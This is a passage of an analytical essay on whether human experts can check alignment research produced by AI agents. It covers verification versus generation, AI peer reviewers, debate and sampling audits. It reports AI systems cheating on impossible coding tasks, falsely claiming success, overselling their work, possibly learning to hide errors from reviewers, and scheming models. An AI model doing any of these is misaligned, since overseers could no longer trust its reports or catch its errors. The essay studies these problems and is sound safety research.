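Lindsey and colleagues don't say how many hours this took. They also knew what the training had rewarded, so the study doesn't show how long a search for an unknown goal would take. One test of *Circuit Oracle*, a system of AI agents that answers questions about attribution graphs, is closer to such a search, because the system has to extract knowledge that models were trained to conceal. Its developers say that without it, experts need hours to get a safety-relevant insight from a graph.

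A failed search is more reassuring when the search was more likely to find a hidden goal if one existed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a search would find an existing goal 25% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. With a search that would find an existing goal 90% of the time, it falls to 1.1%. Lindsey and colleagues think their method would quite likely miss the important computation, so they expect a failed search to provide very modest reassurance.

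Measuring the success rate takes expert time as well. If the true rate is near 50%, estimating it to within 20 percentage points takes about 25 independent searches. At an illustrative 20 expert hours per search, that is 500 hours. The estimate may also be too high, because a goal that researchers planted could be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

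## Is checking research easier than producing it?

Plans to hand alignment research to AI systems rely on the claim that people can recognise good research with less effort than it takes to produce it. Alignment researchers have argued about this claim since at least 2022.

### Leike's case for delegating

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team and now at Anthropic, claimed in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that checking alignment research is easier than producing it. He finds it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to think of a good one, and he asked what the best of 100 or 1,000,000 machine-written ideas would look like. He proposed building an AI system just trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, and using it to align more capable systems. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work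 faster and try many ideas in parallel.

He also argued that people can't avoid the problem by doing the research themselves. If they can't tell whether an alignment proposal is good, they will struggle to adopt good proposals from human researchers too.

Picking the best of a million ideas takes a very strict reviewer. Suppose 1,000 of them are sound. A reviewer who passes 95% of the sound ideas and 1% of the unsound ones would accept more than ten unsound ideas for every sound one. A stricter reviewer might pass only 10% of the sound ideas but just one in 100,000 of the unsound ones. That reviewer would accept 100 sound ideas and about 10 unsound ones, so 91% of the accepted ideas would be sound. Leike argued in the Alignment Forum discussion of his post that wrongly rejecting good ideas matters much less than accepting bad ones, because more computing can generate others to replace them.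 Even at one minute per idea, reviewing a million ideas would take one person nine working years, so a program or another AI would have to do most of the rejecting.

In the same discussion, Leike doubted that unaided people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals. He was more optimistic about people assisted by AI, which could point out flaws they would otherwise miss. In 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever led an OpenAI team that gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI by building an automated researcher, according to *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP. When the audience at the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* discussed encryption as a counterexample to the claim that checking is easier than producing, Leike replied that the claim only has to hold for the tasks of interest. He thinks it holds for academic research,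 including alignment research.

Leike's recent statements put more weight on the exceptions. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that Claude now writes almost all the research code and reads most of the transcripts, but that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste might become the bottleneck. He has written on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. He gave this as the reason for having Anthropic's automated researchers work on weak-to-strong supervision, where progress might help with fuzzier problems.

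### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the claim that checking is easier than producing draws on a biased set of examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Sudoku belongs to a class called NP, which consists roughly of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that verification is easier than generation for these problems because the class excludes problems that are hard to verify.

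His counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Several replies say that the checker can ask for more than the answer. Another example from the discussion is a semiprime, the product of exactly two primes. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but a reader who gets only the product has to factor it, which may be infeasible. If the two primes come with it, a computer can check the claim quickly. Similarly, a manager who asks for a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't obviously do so.

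Another reply is that reviewing papers is easier than writing them. But reviewers don't have to find every problem, and if missing one carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. (The answer to this was that nobody would feel competent to write papers either.)

The most useful reply for AI-assisted checking came from a commenter who said it's hard to tell whether code has a security flaw but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking C programs that misbehave, and found that laypeople could quickly see the trick once someone pointed it out. Being able to confirm reports easily helps reviewers reject bad work, but fixing every flaw an AI reports doesn't prove that the code is free of flaws.

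Wentworth later returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he traces his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. If they are, people can delegate almost any problem.

### One crisp claim and one fuzzy one

Suppose an AI agent reports that a certain message makes a model reveal a secret password. The agent may have tried thousands of messages to find it, but an expert can send it to the model and see the result within a minute. Leike is clearly right that checking is easier than producing in this case.

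Now suppose the agent reports that no message will make the model reveal the password. This claim is just as crisp, because everyone agrees on what would count as a failure, but it's much harder to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens, so the expert can't try them all. Wentworth's objection and the reply to it both apply here. The expert can reject the claim and ask for a system in which the model never receives the password, which is easy to check.

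For a fuzzy example, suppose the agent reports that a new training method makes models honest, based on 500 test conversations, and concludes that a more capable successor will also be honest. An expert might see in an afternoon that the idea is promising, a judgment Leike said he finds easy. A critic might also notice that the wording of the questions reveals that they are a test, and the expert could confirm this quickly.

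Accepting the conclusion is harder, because it has to hold in every situation the successor will meet. Nobody knows how to design a successor that is obviously honest, so the expert can't ask for a design that is easier to check. In this example, Leike's argument is convincing for finding promising ideas and rejecting bad ones, and Wentworth's is convincing for deciding that an idea is safe to rely on.

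### Choosing by appearance

The discussion of Leike's post includes a calculation that illustrates the limits of judging alignment proposals by appearance. Suppose 2^200 of the texts an AI could write look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. If the AI picks one of the promising-looking proposals at random, the chance that it is correct is one in 2^100. Asking for proposals that look promising can't improve these odds, because all 2^200 already look promising.

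The counting argument is weak evidence about how many proposals will be correct. It applies equally to human researchers, who sometimes write correct proposals because they don't pick at random from everything that sounds convincing. An AI that had learned from their work might not pick at random either.

One commenter thought that fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work if the evaluation is short. With a long evaluation and well-informed critics, the commenter expected good work to become easier than fooling the reviewer fairly quickly, depending on the kind of work. If that's right, a longer check may improve the research an AI learns to produce, as well as catch more of its errors.

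People may first have to learn how to judge the work. Another commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps 10% of the effort that had gone into learning to recognise a good cipher. Like building a test, this learning is done once and can serve many later checks. But even after all that effort, nobody has proved that AES is secure.

### Errors that reviewers miss

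Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that human review could leave the most important errors in place. They imagine a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next one. The final product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument concerns honest errors, but deliberate sabotage by the AI would make the research even harder to check.

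Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can reliably tell whether a photo contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. But Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. If they had trained an AI on their ratings of physics papers, it would probably have learned to assume the aether too, and they would then have approved its work.

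Alignment research depends on at least two judgements of this kind. Researchers can't directly measure how a very capable model will behave when it could do serious harm, so they have to judge what they can infer from tests on safer substitutes. They also have to combine many results that may share the same weaknesses.

Human researchers make mistakes in both producing and checking research, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes to be harder to find in research done by AI. One reason is that training an agent on human approval removes the errors people notice but may leave those they miss.

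Suppose a body of research has 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80. If training removes 90% of those 80 and none of the other 20, then 28 errors remain, and reviewers miss 20 of them, which is 71% instead of 20%. The research is better, but the same number of errors get through review. That number would rise if training also taught the agent to make its errors less noticeable, which Bowkis and colleagues think could happen. Reviewers who find only eight errors might also trust the rest of the research too much.

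The errors may also be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under study that it is being tested. Some alignment solutions may depend on concepts that people can't follow at all.

The evidence that today's models produce misleading work is fairly good. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems often oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. But people caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. No one has measured how many errors experts miss.

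### What more hours would fix

The table separates the problems by whether extra checking time would help.

| Problem | Would more expert hours help? |
|---|---|
| There are too many papers to read carefully | Yes |
| The agent makes mistakes that people wouldn't | Partly, because somebody first has to think of looking for them |
| The reviewers' own judgement is biased | Very little, unless they use the time to get a different kind of evidence |
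| Many papers rely on the same assumption | Only if the hours go into testing the assumption |
| People can't follow the argument | No |

The file name is a good example of the second row. A reviewer who thinks to check file names needs a few seconds, while one who doesn't could spend 40 hours on the statistics and miss the problem. After the first such case, a laboratory can add file names to a checklist, so at least some unfamiliar mistakes should become quicker to catch.

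A biased reviewer is more like the checkers in the first section who all overlook the same flaw, because rereading the paper leads to the same conclusion. An experiment might change the reviewer's mind, as the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 eventually helped convince physicists that the aether did not exist.

### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

An overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make them all misleading.

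Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, so the odds are 1 to 4. Each paper reports a reassuring result that is half as likely if the model is scheming, so each independent paper halves the odds. But suppose there is also a chance q that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. After n papers,

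new odds = old odds × (q + (1 − q)/2^n).

| Papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

Someone who treats ten papers as independent underestimates the risk about a hundredfold. Checking each paper more carefully wouldn't reveal this, because each one is correct about what it found. Ninety more similar papers would barely change the true risk. If experts instead used their time to reduce the doubt about the theory from 10% to 5%, the risk would fall to 1.3%. It would fall to 0.4% if five of the ten papers used a second theory that was equally doubtful but unrelated to the first.

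Real assessments are harder because nobody has a list of the shared assumptions. Agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, and so may reviewers with the same background. The overlap in mistakes can also change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this becomes unreliable at once.

Experts could base the assessment on a few key papers, which would be easier to combine. But if an agent chooses the papers, the experts have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from engineering safety cases, such as diagrams that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

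### Results and arguments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about a large part of alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is what he calls "number-go-up" research, where a score measures success, as it did for Anthropic's automated researchers. Next is normal science, where people learn from experiments and observations. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can only judge it by "just thinking about it".

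Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles normal science. Humanity has a good record of evaluating normal science, so he thinks people should be optimistic about evaluating this part. The record is much weaker for the conceptual work he gives as examples, including philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

Empirical work and conceptual argument can be hard to separate in practice. An experiment can show that a model behaved honestly in a test, but people need an argument to decide whether it would behave the same way if it had the power to do serious harm. Even so, Carlsmith thinks that automating the empirical work would help a great deal with automating the rest, partly because AI agents could do a huge amount of testing.

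Trouble with evaluation could also slow capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, because it too involves fuzzy judgements, such as which idea to test in a large training run. If developers can't train AI systems to make these judgements well, automation will help capabilities research less. In a reply to comments, Carlsmith says that without a specific reason to think otherwise, he would expect automating alignment research to be about as hard as automating other sophisticated intellectual work.

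He does see the difficulty of evaluating alignment as a reason to expect it to be harder. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay explains that developers can ultimately measure capabilities by something objective, such as revenue, but have to rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. They can also recover from a failed capabilities project and try again. Evaluation problems would therefore probably slow both kinds of research, but alignment more.

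### Claims that are unsafe to test

For some claims, the most informative check is too dangerous to run. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Giving a drug to patients shows directly whether it works but could kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it would do in a person.

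A company that wants an AI to make money can move gradually from safe feedback to direct feedback. It can first train the AI on the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. Each step has more financial and legal risk, but the company can usually survive a mistake and learn from it. The answer to a hard question such as "is this a good research idea?" eventually shows up in benchmark scores.

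An alignment team can also start safely, with a small model in a closed environment, and move on to a stronger one in a realistic simulation. The last step would be to give a very capable model real power and see whether the model misuses it. If it does, the team may not get to try again. Griffin notes that the safe alternatives have problems too, since an AI trained to produce research that looks good to human evaluators may learn only how to make research look good to them.

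More expert hours wouldn't remove this limit. A team could spend years studying the safe tests and still have to guess how much evidence they provide about the last step. Griffin thinks automated alignment research may not keep up unless somebody finds tests that are both fairly safe and fairly direct.

A commenter on his note adds that even if one expert understands the whole argument for a model's safety, the official or chief executive who makes the decision may not. The commenter compares this to the US Army officers who had to trust physicists' calculations that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Different experts could each vouch for one part of the argument, but the commenter wouldn't rely on that with the world at stake.

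### How strong are the replies?

The main reply to these arguments is that later work often exposes earlier errors. Developers release many models, each only somewhat more capable than the last, so they can correct their methods as they go. Leike makes this argument in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Researchers at Anthropic have also described a plan to audit a model several times during development. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they would go back to an earlier stage of training and try again.

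An audit should catch many errors before anyone relies on them, but the result depends on how good the audit is. Suppose each training attempt has a 50% chance of producing a misaligned model, and the audit misses 25% of those. Then 20% of the models that pass are misaligned, however many attempts the team makes. That is much better than 50%, but only a better audit or better training would lower it further.

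Gradual progress also helps only if the next model resembles the last one in relevant ways. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning or their actions are obviously deceptive. A method that has worked only on such models hasn't been tested on harder cases.

Human research has the same faults. People share assumptions, oversell their results and approve flawed papers, so a fair standard for AI research is human research, not perfection. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and give reasons to expect AI research to be worse, but they have no measured error rates for either. Their strongest reason is probably that the agents share weights and training data, since a thousand copies of one model are less independent than a thousand people.

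Leike points out that people also need to evaluate human proposals, but one commenter on his post thought the greater danger was that people would accept those proposals too easily, because informal arguments often look good and contain hidden flaws. If so, keeping AI out of the research wouldn't remove the need for better ways of checking it.

Finally, evidence can be useful without being conclusive. The ten papers in the example lowered the estimated chance of scheming from 20% to 2.5%, even though they all relied on one doubtful theory. A developer who knows that the figure is 2.5% can still decide to wait or to release the model with restrictions, but would see little reason to do either if they believed it was 0.02%.

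## How much of the checking can AI systems do?

Experts can also hand part of the checking to AI systems. An AI reviewer can raise p, the yield of the results that reach an expert, by rejecting bad results first. It can also lower v, the hours per check, by showing the expert where a flaw might be.

Suppose such an AI reviewer rejects 70% of unsound results and mistakenly rejects 10% of sound ones (illustrative figures again). If 25 of 100 candidates are sound, about 45 would get through, and half of those would be sound. At 20 hours a check, experts would spend 40 hours per sound result instead of 80. They would still need to check all 45, because half of the results a team accepted on the AI reviewer's judgment alone would be unsound.

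### Planted errors

Nobody has a full list of the errors in a real paper, so researchers test AI reviewers by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet et al., 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors were in the mathematics or the numbers, some misreported a cited paper, and some were more general, such as an abstract that contradicts the rest of the text. Twelve AI reviewers read the altered papers, along with clean copies to measure how often they raised false alarms. The table lists some of these reviewers and the share of planted errors each one caught.

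| AI reviewer | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | Built in | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |

Skepthical, the team's own system, runs code to check numbers, uses computer algebra to check equations and downloads the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could also run code and download papers, but it wrote no scripts when given one sentence of instructions. Even with detailed instructions, it never fetched a cited paper in the astrophysics runs. Skepthical, which has to fetch them, caught 47% of the citation errors in those runs, while no other system caught more than 27%. A laboratory should probably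 make such steps compulsory instead of letting the agent decide whether to do them.

Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and a panel of AI judges and automatic checks found only 2.8% of them clearly false. Objections to mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that uses Lean to check proofs written in ordinary language, also raised false alarms. Experts who audited it found that it had marked 11 of 56 correct proofs as containing an error.

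Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, weak experiments and novelty because these are harder to score. Most of the human reviewers' objections to the two agent-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied were about these problems. There is also some evidence that AI reviewers are bad at noticing what is missing from a paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the papers. A paper that reports only the one analysis that worked has the same kind of omission.

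### Seven minutes per criticism

An AI reviewer's objections also take time to read. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI agents.

The scientists considered 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. But the correct AI criticisms were more often important. 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human reviewer's. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had mentioned.

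The scientists spent 469 hours on this work, or about seven minutes per rating, counting both ratings when two scientists rated the same criticism. At that rate, a wrong criticism wastes very little of a 20-hour check. The average is a little misleading, because each scientist read a paper once and then rated dozens of criticisms of it. Someone who gets only five criticisms still has to read the paper, so each criticism takes longer on average. Acting on a correct criticism can also take far longer than seven minutes if it calls for a new experiment.

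None of these three studies timed experts both with and without an AI reviewer, so nobody knows how many hours the reviewer saves. All three used models that now have newer versions, which probably catch more errors.

### Reviewers with different roles

Some systems split the reviewing among several agents. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, a system built at Microsoft that designs algorithms and proves results about them. Separate reviewing agents look for gaps in the proof, check whether the result is new, read the code, check that the work answers the original question, and try to break the algorithm with extreme cases. Another agent combines their reports and decides whether the work goes back for revision.

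Nearly every result took about ten rounds and close to a million tokens. Early drafts almost always had serious problems, including bugs, incomplete proofs and exaggerated claims, and different reviewers tended to catch different kinds. The system also found an error in a published privacy proof and gave a counterexample with just three items. (The authors of that proof, Kulkarni among them, acknowledge the problem too.)

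Kulkarni says the reviews caught many bugs but don't guarantee correctness. For some of the clustering results, Kulkarni looked over the proofs without verifying every line, and warns that gaps may remain. The paper gives no count of the bugs the agents caught, so it can't show how many they missed. Ten rounds of AI review use no expert time and presumably raise the yield a good deal. But the final check may not get any shorter, because the errors left after ten rounds are likely to be hard to find.

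It isn't clear how much the separate roles contribute. Skepthical also divides the work among specialists, and it caught 70.6% of the astrophysics errors. But when Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 alone a shorter version of the detailed instructions, it caught 68.9%, a difference within the noise. Litvak's increase from 71 to 93 came from pooling different models and tools. A team with a limited budget might therefore do better to use several different models than to give one model several roles. Litvak did not measure false alarms, though, and these also accumulate when reviewers are pooled.

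### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that each side will point out the flaws in the other's case, so the judge only has to examine the points in dispute.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that debate between AI systems can require very little of the judge's attention. In a calculation with a billion simple steps, for example, one debater writes down the result of every step, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of s steps, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 33 for a billion steps. The proof assumes that the judge never gets a step wrong and that the question has an exact definition. Whether a model will stay honest when it has real power is not defined that exactly, and there is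 no single step the judge could check to settle it.

People make much less reliable judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between two statements about a scientific or technical topic, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below 50% because the team had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single adviser, for claims about COVID-19.

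An accuracy of 57.6% is modestly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which gives a margin of error of around ten points either way. Each debate was at most 600 words and would take about three minutes to read. If a judge with that accuracy screened candidates of which 25% were sound, about 31% of the accepted ones would be sound. The hurried five-hour check in the first section did only slightly better, at 32%, and neither is good enough to rely on.

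Experts would probably do better than these judges. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier studies, debate helped most when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Checking research is similar, since an agent can read all the logs and the expert can't. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, although it takes time from more people. Replacing the human judge with an AI gave mixed results. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 85% to 79% with Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that could be due to chance.

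Judges can also be swayed by rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The team kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so those in an ordinary debate might be weaker. But training an AI to win debates would reward it for finding strong ones.

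### Making the work easier to follow

The human reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found the agents' papers hard to read, so clearer writing could reduce v directly. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a model to write maths solutions that a weaker model could check. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the training also made the solutions easier for people with limited time to check. But the model solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness.

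Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that it is easy to check. The solver got 57.0% of school maths problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after rewriting. A single model trained to do both got 22.3%. The rewritten solutions were generally shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them faster.

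The method may be hard to extend to research. Training uses the correct answer to each problem, which nobody has for a fuzzy question. It also rewards the rewriting model for keeping the solver's final answer, but not for keeping its reasoning. A rewritten alignment paper could be easy to read and still make the evidence look tidier than it is.

Better displays might also help people find errors. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared interactive explanations with plain text, again on school maths. People spotted most kinds of error somewhat more often with the interactive versions, but the differences for individual kinds were not statistically significant.

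Nobody seems to have published a test of a tool that summarises the work of many research agents for an expert. One researcher has been building a prototype and described it in a LessWrong comment on Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Each agent gets a "contract" that states its hypothesis and what it has to deliver, and each result comes with a script that repeats the experiment in one click. The display also shows which results share an assumption or a dataset, so an expert who finds a fault in the dataset knows which results it affects. That would help with the ten papers that all depend on one theory. The researcher hasn't yet found a version useful enough to replace their usual way of working with agents.

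Such a tool could also choose which results an expert sees. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 1,000 results at 20 hours per review, that difference would be 1,920 expert hours. The system that needed less review was probably better at flagging its own doubtful work, which a test of accuracy alone wouldn't measure.

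### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may overlook the same errors as the AI that did the research, especially if both run on the same model, as the code monitor and the agents did in Anthropic's August study. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms made by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. This is only weak evidence that AI reviewers miss the same errors, because they all had the same instructions and could make at most five criticisms each, so they may have agreed only on the biggest problems.

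Using an AI reviewer from another developer can help. Claude, for example, noticed that GPT-5.4 Pro's work on AdaBoost had shifted to the wrong quantity. But different developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models may miss the same errors, and no system caught Litvak's seven omissions.

Tests with planted errors can overstate how useful an AI reviewer is in practice. If an agent runs the same reviewer on its drafts and fixes whatever the reviewer finds, only the errors that the reviewer misses are left. A reviewer that catches 70% of planted errors could then be useless for checking that agent's finished work.

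Somebody therefore has to measure how often the reviewer is wrong about the work it will actually check. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. People judged whether 316 objections to 60 papers were justified, and planted 90 errors in other papers to see how many the system missed. For *ProofVerifier* (2026), people spent about 90 hours labelling 864 proofs as right or wrong, which is roughly six minutes per proof. Labelling the same number of research results would take 17,280 hours if each took 20 hours to check.

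### Auditing a sample

Experts can save time by checking only a random sample of the results the AI reviewer accepted. The arithmetic is the same as for the random audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. If 1% of the accepted results are wrong, the chance that 300 random checks find no errors is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and the chance is lower if the error rate is higher. So if experts check 300 results and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If they check 30 and find no errors, they can only say with the same confidence that it is below about 10%.

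| Accepted results checked | Errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Expert hours at 20 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 600 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 6,000 |

The audit takes 6,000 hours however many results there are. If the AI reviewer accepted 10,000 results, that would be 36 minutes of expert time per result, and if it accepted 100,000, less than four minutes. No other method here saves as much expert time. But five experts working 40 hours a week would still need 30 weeks, and a 1% error rate would mean 100 wrong results out of 10,000.

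An audit exposes a bad reviewer quickly. If half of the accepted results are unsound, as in the illustration at the start, the experts will almost certainly find an unsound one within ten checks. Confirming that a reviewer is good takes much longer. Even if only 0.5% of the accepted results are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one wrong result.

Even a disappointing result would be useful. Another commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' argument expects people to distrust AI-written research in general, so that millions of AI-written papers would change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. If people had a measured error rate, they could use it to decide how much to trust AI-written research.

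### When a clean audit misleads

When a decision depends on a single experiment, experts still have to check that experiment directly, even if a random audit has found no errors. An audit of 300 results out of 10,000 accepted ones has only a 3% chance of including the experiment, so it would probably miss an error in it.

An audit also misses errors that the experts don't notice. If they catch two errors in three, 300 clean checks support an upper limit of 1.5% on the error rate, instead of 1%. If they never notice a certain kind of error, the sample will look clean however common that error is. Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error. When two scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated the same criticism, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct. If auditors disagreed that often about whether a result is sound, they couldn't reliably estimate an error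 rate as low as 1%.

Finally, the audit applies only to the AI systems and the kind of work that the experts sampled. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5, given the same instructions, caught 18% of citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. Changing only the instructions moved Claude Code's overall score by more than 30 points. A new research agent, reviewer or topic could therefore require another 6,000-hour audit.

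When only the reviewer changes, experts can reuse some of their old work by giving the new reviewer the 300 results they have already checked. But if those results were all sound, they only show how often the new reviewer raises false alarms. The experts would have to plant errors to learn what it misses. When the research agent changes, they need a fresh sample, because the new agent may make mistakes that the old one didn't. If an audit takes five experts 30 weeks, a laboratory could easily replace both systems before the first audit is finished.

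## Does checking time set the pace of alignment work during a short lead?

The leading AI developer may be only a few months ahead of the next one. It could use part of that lead to have its newest model do alignment research. Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. If they are right, the number of results people can check in that time could determine how much of that work is usable.

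### Six months of checking

As an illustration, suppose a developer has 100 experts who can each spend 20 hours a week on checking. Over 26 weeks they supply 52,000 expert hours, which is enough for 10,400 checks of 5 hours, 2,600 checks of 20 hours or 650 checks of 80 hours.

By a rough estimate, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. With a hundred experts, the developer in the illustration would employ the equivalent of one in six of them. Leading developers don't seem to publish how many of their own staff could check alignment research.

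Fewer people can check any particular kind of result. For the August study's comparison between agents and people, Chen and colleagues wanted researchers with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the failure in question, according to another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The 28 who took part averaged four for each of the seven problems. More such people surely exist, but a single company may employ only a handful for each problem. If ten of the hundred experts can judge one kind of result, they have time for 260 checks of 20 hours, and the other ninety can't help when that time runs out.

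At a yield of 25%, the 2,600 checks of 20 hours each give 650 sound results. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Sound results in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per check | 20 | 66 to 2.3 | 197 to 5,652 |
| Number of experts | 100 | 30 to 300 | 195 to 1,950 |
| Yield | 25% | 5% to 50% | 130 to 1,300 |
| Hours a week per expert | 20 | 5 to 40 | 163 to 1,300 |
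| Weeks available | 26 | 13 to 52 | 325 to 1,300 |

Varying the hours per check from 2.3 to 66 changes the answer most, by a factor of 29. The 2.3 hours is the average that Bai and colleagues measured for AI projects on open interpretability questions, and the 66 hours is the earlier rough estimate for reviewing an agent's paper and reading its logs. The ranges for the other inputs are guesses, and wider ones could change how the inputs rank. The top figure is also too optimistic, because Bai and colleagues' experts worked from a checklist and caught only 63% of the known failures.

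There is even less evidence about the yield. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected both papers, which is compatible with almost any yield below a half. Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its staff's real tasks. None met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. A model can fall short of that standard and still produce many sound results, so this test doesn't give a value for p either.

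### How much the agents can produce

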